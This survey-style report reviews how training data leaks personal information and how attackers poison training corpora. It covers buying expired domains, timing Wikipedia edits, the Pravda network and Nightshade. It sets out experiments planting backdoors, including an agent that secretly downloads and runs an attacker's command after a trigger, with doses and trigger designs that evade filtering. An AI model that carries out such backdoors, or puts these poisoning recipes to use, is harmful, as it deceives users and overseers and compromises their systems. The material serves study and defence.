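Removing duplicates from training data reduces memorisation, because repeated text is its main cause. When Morris and colleagues removed every duplicate and used a large enough dataset, their models reproduced training passages no more often than passages outside the training data. The few passages the models did reproduce were easy to guess. Developers cannot remove duplicates this thoroughly from trillions of tokens, and the FineWeb team found that removing too many can make a model worse. Deduplication also tends to miss short strings, such as an access key that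 appears on thousands of otherwise different pages.

Output filters compare a model's answers with protected text and block close matches. They have some effect, since Liu and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's lower scores to its filters. But small changes in wording can get past a filter, and a strict one also blocks legitimate quotations. The operator must also keep a searchable copy of everything it wants to protect. A filter leaves the text in the model, so it offers no protection once someone can download the parameters.

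Training a model to refuse has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues found that the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced a lot of book text, while the version trained as an assistant reproduced very little. After they fine-tuned the assistant on Murakami's novels, most of the memorised text came back.

Differential privacy is the only one of these methods with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single record can change the result of training:

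P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and a lower ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, including a record can make a given result at most about 2.7 times as likely, ignoring δ. With ε = 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times, which is a weak guarantee. To get the guarantee, the developer caps each record's effect on each parameter update and then adds random noise.

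The noise added in differentially private training hides rare facts along with private ones, so the model learns less from the same data. Training also takes more computation. Repeating a record weakens the privacy guarantee, because ten copies multiply ε by ten. If ε is 1 for a single copy, including that copy can change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most about 2.7. For ten copies, the limit is about 22,000.

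Unlearning means trying to remove the effect of particular data from a model after training. Deleting the data and retraining the model from the start is certain to work, but for a large model it could cost millions of dollars for each round of deletions. Cheaper methods adjust the finished model until it no longer produces the text, but proving that the information is gone is hard. The Llama experiment shows that a model can stop producing a text and still store it, although the experiment did not test unlearning.

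### What data protection law says about scraping

Regulators' clearest decisions on scraped personal data concern Clearview AI, which collected photographs from social media to build a facial recognition database. Regulators in several countries found this unlawful even though the photographs were already public, and the company received fines of millions of dollars, as Hong and colleagues recount.

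These decisions do not settle whether developers may train generative models on scraped personal data. Clearview collected faces to identify people, while chatbot developers usually want general patterns. That difference matters under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a lawful basis for each use of personal data and restricts its reuse for new purposes. The GDPR also limits organisations to collecting the personal data they need, which is hard to reconcile with copying billions of pages in case they prove useful.

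The GDPR covers personal information even when it is public. It has stricter rules for sensitive details such as health or religion, and relaxes them if the person deliberately made the details public. A photograph that someone else posted would not qualify for this exception. European regulators also set a high standard for calling data anonymous, so a developer whose model can reproduce someone's details would struggle to claim that the model contains no personal data.

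American state laws are often looser. California's main privacy law excludes information that a company reasonably believes the person made public, and Oregon's has a similar exception. So a résumé on an open website might be protected in France but not in California. Hong and colleagues argue that these exceptions are too broad, because someone who posts a résumé to find work has not agreed to its use as training data.

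### The Mercor breach

Personal data can also leak directly from the companies that supply training data, without passing through a model. In March 2026, Mercor, which supplies training data from experts, confirmed a breach that led Meta to suspend work with it. Attackers had put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free tool that connects applications to AI services. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

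The data stolen from Mercor appears to include identity documents and recordings of workers' faces and voices, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. Criminals could use these to impersonate the workers, who cannot change their faces the way they would change a stolen password. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes, but Mercor has not confirmed the amount or that the published samples are genuine.

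By 23 April 2026, Mercor faced at least seven proposed class actions. The claimants allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers, as PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports. Mercor disputes the claims and says it complies with the law.

The breach may also have exposed secrets belonging to Mercor's customers. A sample of the allegedly stolen data included material from the workplace chat service Slack and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. A rival could learn from such records which skills a developer is training and how it grades the answers.

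## How can an outsider get poisoned material into a training corpus?

An outsider can poison a model's training data without access to the developer's computers, because developers collect so much of it from web pages that anyone can write. The outsider can publish new pages, buy old web addresses that a dataset already lists, or edit a public site just before someone copies it. Researchers have shown that these methods are practical, but cases where one of them changed a commercial model are much harder to find.

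### Publishing pages for crawlers to copy

The simplest method is to put up a website and wait for crawlers to copy it. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for pages from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. The archive held 37 articles from the network's main English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still only about one page in 50,000, even when compared with a single monthly crawl of two billion pages.

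A page in Common Crawl's archive may never reach a model. To test whether such pages do, DFRLab gave the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model produced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

The same test recovered nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed them, or the model may have learned from them without memorising the wording. The news pages of Glassbridge, a Chinese network, load their text with code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler does not run such code, so it saved empty pages.

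### Buying addresses that a dataset lists

When an image dataset lists only captions and web addresses, the owner of an address can change the picture after the dataset is published. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers saw one picture and later users receive another.

An attacker can gain control of training images without breaking into anything, by buying the domains that host them. Domains expire when their owners stop paying, and then anyone can buy them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 41,000 pictures) or COYO-700M. On the day COYO-700M came out, less than $1,000 would already buy control of 0.1% of its images, because collecting the addresses had taken almost a year and some domains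 had expired in the meantime.

The team bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded it. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but served no images. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images and keeping the original captions. A model trained on that copy to match images with text misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time.

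After the team's warning, the maintainers of six datasets published digital fingerprints of their images, so that a download program can reject a picture that has changed. The most popular download program gained an option to check these fingerprints. However, three large datasets released after the warning had none.

### Editing a site just before the copy

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and developers normally train on a downloaded snapshot of it rather than the live site. English Wikipedia made a snapshot twice a month. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but if a false edit is on a page when the snapshot program copies it, the edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer later removes it from the site. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

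The attacker has to predict when the program will copy a given article and make the edit shortly before then, so that it isn't reversed first. The program worked through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so an attacker could use past snapshots to predict the time to within about half an hour in most cases. About a third of reversals took more than an hour, so some edits could last long enough to be copied.

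Combining these figures, the team estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits to test this. The estimate assumes that nothing else stops the attacker. Wikipedia can block accounts and limit how fast they edit, so an attacker is unlikely to reach 6.5%. But an attacker who cared about only a few articles could try each one several times.

Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher estimated rate than English, and the highest was 25.3%. Developers also rely more on Wikipedia in languages with little other text. Wikipedia is only a tiny part of a mostly English corpus such as Olmo 3's, but a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough for some attacks.

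The team suggested copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back until volunteers had time to correct it. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report a fix.

### What attackers want

| Aim | What the attacker wants from the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling a model | Poor performance in general or across a whole field | Offering crawlers code full of bugs |
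| Planting a backdoor | Normal behaviour until a chosen trigger appears in the input | A coding model that adds a security flaw when it sees a certain phrase |
| Shifting beliefs | A false claim repeated as fact | Thousands of copies of a political story |
| Promoting a product | Recommendations for a brand | Invented reviews and rankings |
| Protest | Higher costs or worse results for developers who scrape | Altered artwork and pages of nonsense |

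These aims overlap, since a protester may well want to disable a model, but they require different amounts of secrecy. A backdoor is useless once the developer finds it, while a protester may want publicity.

The line between promotion and poisoning is unclear. Companies already write web pages in the hope that chatbots will mention their products. A commentator in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* says this works in much the same way as poisoning, and that what you call it depends on your perspective.

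### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to shift a model's beliefs. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 as a system of more than 190 websites, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

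The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people seem to read them. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the network's sites. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suspects that the articles are meant for AI models and calls the tactic "LLM grooming". Its researchers describe this motive only as a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

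The most widely quoted figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time when asked about 15 false stories it had spread. They also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but not that it explains this network.

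A peer-reviewed audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. It put 13 questions to four chatbots on 22 April 2025, repeating them from two countries and in several sessions. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most answers that cited Pravda warned that the claim was unverified or disputed, and only four used the site to support it.

The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions. They also say it used obscure questions designed to get past safeguards and counted some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. The two audits tested different sets of chatbots, and the second took place almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, so some developers may have blocked the sites by then.

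Nearly all the citations of Pravda came from questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. The researchers therefore attribute the citations to data voids, subjects with little reliable information, rather than to deliberate grooming. They argue that successful grooming would have affected answers to broader questions too.

That argument is less convincing than the figures. A propagandist who floods the web will succeed first on subjects that nobody else has written about, so a data void may be where grooming works. Lawfare describes how a story spread through fringe websites can fill such a gap. The audit does give good reason to think ordinary users rarely see these claims, although 13 questions are a small sample.

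### Why a citation does not prove poisoning

Neither audit shows that Pravda articles changed a model during training. Many chatbots use retrieval, so one that cites a Pravda page may have found it through a web search without its model ever having trained on it. Sadeghi and Blachez describe the network as infiltrating "retrieved data".

An operator can immediately block a website from a chatbot's search results, but has no simple way to remove a page's influence from a trained model.

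How quickly a chatbot repeats a planted claim can help show whether it got the claim from training data or a web search. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. That is far too fast for pretraining, so despite the post's title, the chatbots probably found the ranking through a web search.

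A better test would compare two models, with web search turned off, that differ only in whether their training data included the suspect pages. Outsiders cannot do this with commercial models. DFRLab's test of the pretrained Llama model is the closest substitute, but it could not measure the Pravda network's influence because most of the network's articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. The RT result is also limited, because a model that can reproduce an article may still contradict its claims when answering questions about them.

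DFRLab nevertheless predicts that Pravda's pages in Common Crawl will "almost certainly" skew future models. That depends on whether developers keep those pages. *TildeOpen LLM*, for example, removes the network's domains from its data. But blocking domains will miss copies of the same stories on other sites, where most of them originated.

### How Nightshade alters images

Some artists use poisoning to defend their work. Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago, changes a picture so that it looks almost the same to people but misleads an image generator trained on it. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes the program as a deterrent against developers who ignore requests not to scrape.

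Suppose an artist wants models to confuse dogs with cats. The program starts with a picture of a dog and an ordinary caption about a dog. It then has an image generator make a typical picture of a cat, called the anchor, and looks for a small change to the dog picture that solves this problem:

minimise the distance between F(dog picture + change) and F(anchor)

F is the part of an image generator that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its features. The program also limits how visible the change can be. A person still sees a dog, and the caption still matches, but the numbers are now close to those for a cat. A model that trains on enough such pictures learns to draw cats when users ask for dogs.

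The attack relies on the small number of pictures of any one subject, because the attacker has to outweigh only those pictures. Shan and colleagues examined a dataset of 600 million captioned images and found that more than 92% of the subjects each appeared in under 0.04% of the captions.

In tests on four image generators, about 100 altered pictures were usually enough to corrupt a model's images of a subject. The damage spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" also affected "puppy" and "husky". Poisoning 250 subjects in one model, with 100 pictures each, made it perform worse than a 2017 system on standard measures of image quality and accuracy.

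These were small training runs. One model trained from scratch on a million images, and the other three were existing models trained further on 100,000 new ones. The attack on 250 subjects added 25,000 altered pictures to 100,000 clean ones. Shan and colleagues also found that an attack needs altered pictures equal to about 2% of the clean pictures of related subjects. Pictures related to "dragon" made up 0.104% of the large dataset, or about 624,000 images. At that 2% rate, an attack on a model trained from scratch on the whole dataset would need about 12,500 altered pictures of dragons.

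### Tools that undo the protection

Nightshade and Glaze, an older program that tries to stop models from copying an artist's style, have been downloaded almost nine million times in total, according to the University of Cambridge. Neither offers reliable protection. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reports that a strengthened version of Glaze worked no better than the original against an imitator who first cleaned the pictures with ordinary image-enlarging software.

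Anyone can download Nightshade, so Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used protection tools like it to make altered pictures and trained a detector on them. The detector caught 99.98% of Nightshade images without wrongly flagging any clean ones, and it could then remove the alterations. The filters that Shan and colleagues had tested earlier caught at most about half of the altered images, while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones.

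Nightshade still serves its purpose if developers can only detect the altered pictures. Shan and colleagues point out that if developers discard those pictures, the artists' work stays out of the training data. Removing the alterations is more serious, because the developer can then train on the restored picture. Artists also cannot add stronger protection to copies that a developer has already downloaded. The LightShed team says it published the method to warn artists and encourage better tools.

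### Protest campaigns in 2026

Newer campaigns target text and code. Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages, and a crawler that follows one receives code with deliberate errors. The organisers consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and want to "inflict damage" on it, according to Futurism. An anonymous source told The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

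*Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a program with a more modest aim. It feeds scrapers endless nonsense to try to make scraping too expensive to continue. Nonsense is probably a weak poison, since Mohri and colleagues found that large models tolerate a lot of scrambled text. Buggy code that looks normal may be harder to filter and to ignore.

The best argument for these campaigns is that site owners have few other ways to enforce a refusal to be scraped. If scraped data might be harmful, developers have a reason to respect opt-outs or pay for a licence.

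The main argument against these poisoning efforts is that they may harm the wrong people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini to make* warns that large AI companies filter their data heavily, while specialised systems in hospitals and banks may have fewer checks. False pages can also mislead human readers. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can often manipulate models but doubts that this counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. Self-defence is a stronger justification for Nightshade, which affects only developers who take the artist's pictures, than for Poison Fountain, whose organisers want to damage AI in general.

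### Known attacks on commercial models

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison two image datasets. They searched for domains that had changed owner and now served different pictures. They found a single match in one dataset, a reseller showing advertisements, and none in the sample they checked from the other.

Evidence of later attacks is also weak. Llama reproduced the RT article, which shows that propaganda can get through a large developer's filters. But RT also publishes for human readers, so the article may not have been aimed at training data, and nobody has shown that it changed the model's answers. The chatbot audits measured answers that could have come from web searches rather than training data. Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain has damaged any model.

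Some attacks may still have succeeded without anyone noticing. Outsiders cannot search most leading developers' training data for planted pages, and a backdoor would stay hidden until someone used its trigger.

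## How much poison does it take, and does it survive later training?

In experiments, a few hundred poisoned documents have been enough to plant a simple backdoor, and the number needed hardly changes as the training corpus grows. Making an AI agent run an attacker's command takes far more poison. Clean post-training removes some planted behaviours but leaves others almost unchanged.

### Which of four behaviours lasted

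Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran the first test of whether poison in pretraining data still affects a model after post-training, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models of five sizes from scratch, ranging from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. For each planted behaviour, 0.1% of the tokens came from poisoned documents that looked like conversations with a chatbot. They then trained the models to be assistants using clean worked examples and preference pairs, including some that taught the models to refuse harmful requests.

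| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered replies |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private instructions | Yes | Larger poisoned models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | A consistent bias towards the planted answer |

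Without the trigger, the models with the gibberish backdoor wrote as well as clean ones, so ordinary testing would not have exposed it.

The planted beliefs need no trigger, so they could affect anyone who asks about the subject. To measure them, the team gave each model two prepared answers, for instance, each favouring a different printer brand, and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. This is a weaker test than checking what the model writes unprompted, though the team also shows an example of a model generating the false statement that California is larger than Texas.

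The safety training overwrote the backdoor for harmful requests, but the trigger still often made the model's reply incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn anything as complex as a coherent answer to a harmful question.

They then tried smaller doses of the gibberish poison. A dose of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and at 0.001%, or one million tokens, the backdoor still clearly survived post-training. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so these results cannot show whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number of poisoned tokens. In Olmo 3's pretraining corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, a 0.001% share would be 59 million tokens.

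### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the corpus to separate the two possibilities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained versions of the two smallest on half and double that amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

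The planted behaviour was again to produce gibberish after a trigger. The team measured this by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 200 means the text is about as hard to predict as a random choice among 200 tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in each model, after training on a similar number of poisoned documents.

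The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. For a model with N parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, their share of the corpus is:

share = (250 × 1,680) / (20 × N) = 21,000 / N

Doubling the model's size therefore halves the share of the corpus that an attacker must poison. If the attack required a fixed 0.1% of the corpus, the attacker would have to write twice as many documents.

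| Model or corpus | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion parameters | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| Olmo 3's pretraining corpus | 5.9 trillion | 0.000007% | 3.5 million |

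The last row is a calculation, since nobody has tested 250 documents in a corpus that large. If the pattern holds, bigger corpora help the attacker, because the developer collects from more places where someone could plant a document while the number of documents needed stays the same.

A plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to correct what the model has learned about the trigger. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text they are trained on.

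The researchers checked the result with a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text alone.

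### A backdoor in a command-line agent

An agent that runs commands on a user's computer could do much more damage than a model that outputs gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make such an agent download and run a program from an attacker's server. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent using clean worked examples, preference pairs and reinforcement learning.

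The team compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which the company's own staff might type.

The team had the agent answer each test prompt 32 times and counted the prompt as a success if at least one answer contained the attacker's command. The paper's headline figures use this measure, and its appendix gives the rate for single attempts.

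| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | At least one success in 32 attempts | Single attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

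Hu and colleagues justify the first measure by arguing that a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt rate is the relevant measure for one user making one request.

Repeated attempts help the attacker less than the single-attempt rates suggest. If each attempt with the 1.7-billion-parameter model had the same independent 10.9% chance of success, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed about 98% of the time (1 − 0.891³²). The measured rate was 51.9%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain prompts and training runs, and repeating a request that the backdoor does not affect helps little.

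The agents only had to write the command, not run it. In a sample of commands produced with the ordinary-text trigger, another model judged that 98.5% would have worked.

The poison did not reduce the models' abilities. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The finished agents also very rarely wrote the attacker's command without the trigger. They never did so on a standard set of command-line tasks, and did so in at most 0.06% of attempts on trigger-free versions of the rare-string prompts. Models trained without poison never wrote it.

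These checks don't show how closely the backdoor is tied to the company's name. The prompts with the ordinary-text trigger were requests to set up software, but the reported controls did not include setup requests with other companies' file paths.

Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may also come from the difference in prompts rather than the triggers. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to a setup request, but the rare-string prompts were unrelated tasks, and the team had removed any that asked for a download or an installation.

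The form of the poison mattered a great deal. Documents that described the planted behaviour as a fact produced the rates in the table, while sample conversations that showed it produced a rate of only 3.2% for the largest model with the ordinary-text trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training easily replaces a learned pattern of conversation but does nothing to correct false information the model has learned about what a situation requires. The descriptive documents are also harder to filter out than fake conversations, because they look like ordinary prose.

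### Comparing the doses

The three experiments use different measures of dose, but all can be converted to tokens. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million and 0.0005% is 500,000.

| Experiment | Poisoned tokens | Share of corpus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | 1 million | 0.001% | Survived post-training |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, largest model | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Worked reliably after pretraining |
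| Hu and colleagues, agent, ordinary text | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% of prompts in 32 attempts |
| Hu and colleagues, agent, rare string | 100 million | 0.1% | 10.5% of prompts in 32 attempts |
| Hu and colleagues, agent, rare string | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts |

The smallest agent dose in the table is slightly larger than the dose that reliably produced gibberish in a 13-billion-parameter model. In the agent, it worked on 1.4% of prompts and in only 0.07% of single attempts. That is still above the rate of zero on the same tasks without the trigger, but it comes from one training run.

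The agent poison came in short documents of about 200 tokens, so 500,000 tokens made 2,500 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 250 of these, the agents never wrote the attacker's command at any model size. The well-known figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a gibberish backdoor measured before post-training, and doesn't show how much poison an attacker would need for a more useful backdoor. The full agent dose had about 240 times as many tokens as the 250 gibberish documents.

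It is also unclear whether a fixed number of poisoned documents works equally well for agents at every scale. In one set of single runs, the team put 50,000 of them into corpora of different sizes, using the rare-string trigger. The final success rates in 32 attempts were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest.

Chance differences between training runs probably explain much of this. The run that reached 20.8% used a tenth as much poison as the three main runs with a model of the same size, yet those runs reached between 0.3% and 9.4%.

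### Are larger models easier to poison?

Hu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. Their main experiment used the same corpus and poison for all three model sizes, and average success rose with size for both triggers. But individual runs varied widely. With the ordinary-text trigger, success in 32 attempts ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% for the smallest model, 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle one and 87.9% to 96.7% for the largest.

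The earlier experiments give weaker support. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more of their prompts, but saw no clear effect of model size on the other behaviours. Souly and colleagues increased the size of the model and the corpus together, and found that the same number of poisoned documents still works as both grow, but this design can't separate the effect of model size from that of corpus size.

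A larger model may also be better at carrying out whatever it has learned, including a planted command. The trend would then be real, but it might not continue at the same rate. Three model sizes up to 4 billion parameters are too few to predict what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger.

### What clean post-training removes

In the agent experiment, post-training made the backdoor usable. With the ordinary-text trigger, the largest model's average success in 32 attempts was 30.2% after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. That figure rose to 92.0% after training on the worked examples, then hardly changed during preference training and reinforcement learning.

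Further training weakened other planted behaviours. Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching models on German questions with English answers, which contradicted the backdoor. The backdoor's success rate fell to almost zero in the model they had poisoned during pretraining. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model they had poisoned after pretraining, 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30%.

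A backdoor seems most likely to disappear when the clean examples show the opposite behaviour. Safety training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests, which would explain why that backdoor did not survive in 2024. Ordinary post-training has no examples of what to do after a rare string or a particular file path, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't easily write examples to counter it.

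Safety training does not always remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that some backdoors survived it, especially in larger models, but the researchers had planted them by fine-tuning rather than through pretraining data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoored models, warns that training against attacks sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it.

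### Poisoning the post-training data

An attacker who can reach post-training data needs far fewer poisoned examples, because the datasets are smaller and teach the model how to behave. Access is harder because developers check this data more closely, but some of it comes from contractors and users.

The fixed-number pattern appears here too. Souly and colleagues planted the German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At each size, it took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only after a trigger, and again the amount of clean data made little difference.

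They fitted a formula to each set of results, but warn that other formulas would fit almost as well. By these formulas, a hundredfold increase in the dataset raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about three for Llama and five for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training settings had a larger effect. Changing how strongly each example adjusted the model moved the number needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 to 90.

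More complex behaviours seem to need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make an agent secretly use one of its tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, but runs with about 1,000 or more often did. The share of poisoned data did not decide the outcome, since 750 examples failed even when they made up 49% of the data.

Clean examples still matter because they teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. When *SilentCall*'s datasets contained at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary prompts. With too little clean data, the model misbehaves more often without the trigger, which makes the attack easier to notice.

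Later training on clean data can deactivate a backdoor planted by poisoning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave the attack a success rate above 90%, but preference training on clean data then deactivated the backdoor.

Preference training was less effective in *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisoned worked examples of reasoning. After preference training on 10,000 samples of mathematical reasoning, the attack still succeeded more than half the time, and the model had become worse at legitimate tasks. That test used only one small model. The two results suggest that preference training does not reliably remove the effects of poisoning, especially when it covers a different subject from the poisoned data.

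### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Poisoned examples normally show or describe the unwanted behaviour. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which the examples did neither, and called it subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment and repeat it with openly available models.

The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it says "cat" more often than before, although the lists never mentioned animals.

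Neither a person checking those lists nor a filter for suspicious content would find anything wrong with them. This matters for distillation because if a harmful trait could pass as easily as a love of cats, developers could not make the data safe by reading it.

The signal seems to lie in which numbers the teacher produces more often. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's lists with artificial ones that preserved only how often each number came first. In models with 160 million parameters, the artificial lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the effect. A preference for cats apparently makes some numbers slightly more likely, and training a student to produce those numbers also shifts it towards cats.

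That explanation requires the teacher and the student to connect numbers and animals in the same accidental way. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that this is why the two models must start from the same parameters. It also cites earlier findings that paraphrasing the data, or shuffling the numbers within each answer, destroys the signal. The shuffling result is hard to reconcile with the results from the artificial lists, which also didn't keep the original order, but the experiments used different models.

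Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile and depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,000-by-4,000 table of parameters, LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, which differed between animals, and it disappeared when the team trained all the parameters.

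The effect also depended on the student seeing similar instructions in training and testing. A Qwen model normally named wolves as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After it was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it named them 50.4% of the time when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but only 12.9% when the test left them out.

These results make subliminal learning an unreliable way to attack a model. A company that trains on a rival's answers is probably safe from it, because the two models normally start from different parameters. A developer that uses one version of its own model to write training data for another has more reason to worry. The original experiments also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Outsiders cannot check whether LoRA explains those results, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning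 service works.

Testing a student only for its teacher's trait may also miss related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

### Untested conditions

The largest model in the three pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest agent had 4 billion. Leading models are far larger and often train on many more tokens per parameter than the 25 used for the largest poisoned agent. Clean training slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor, so the extra text could also weaken backdoors in leading models.

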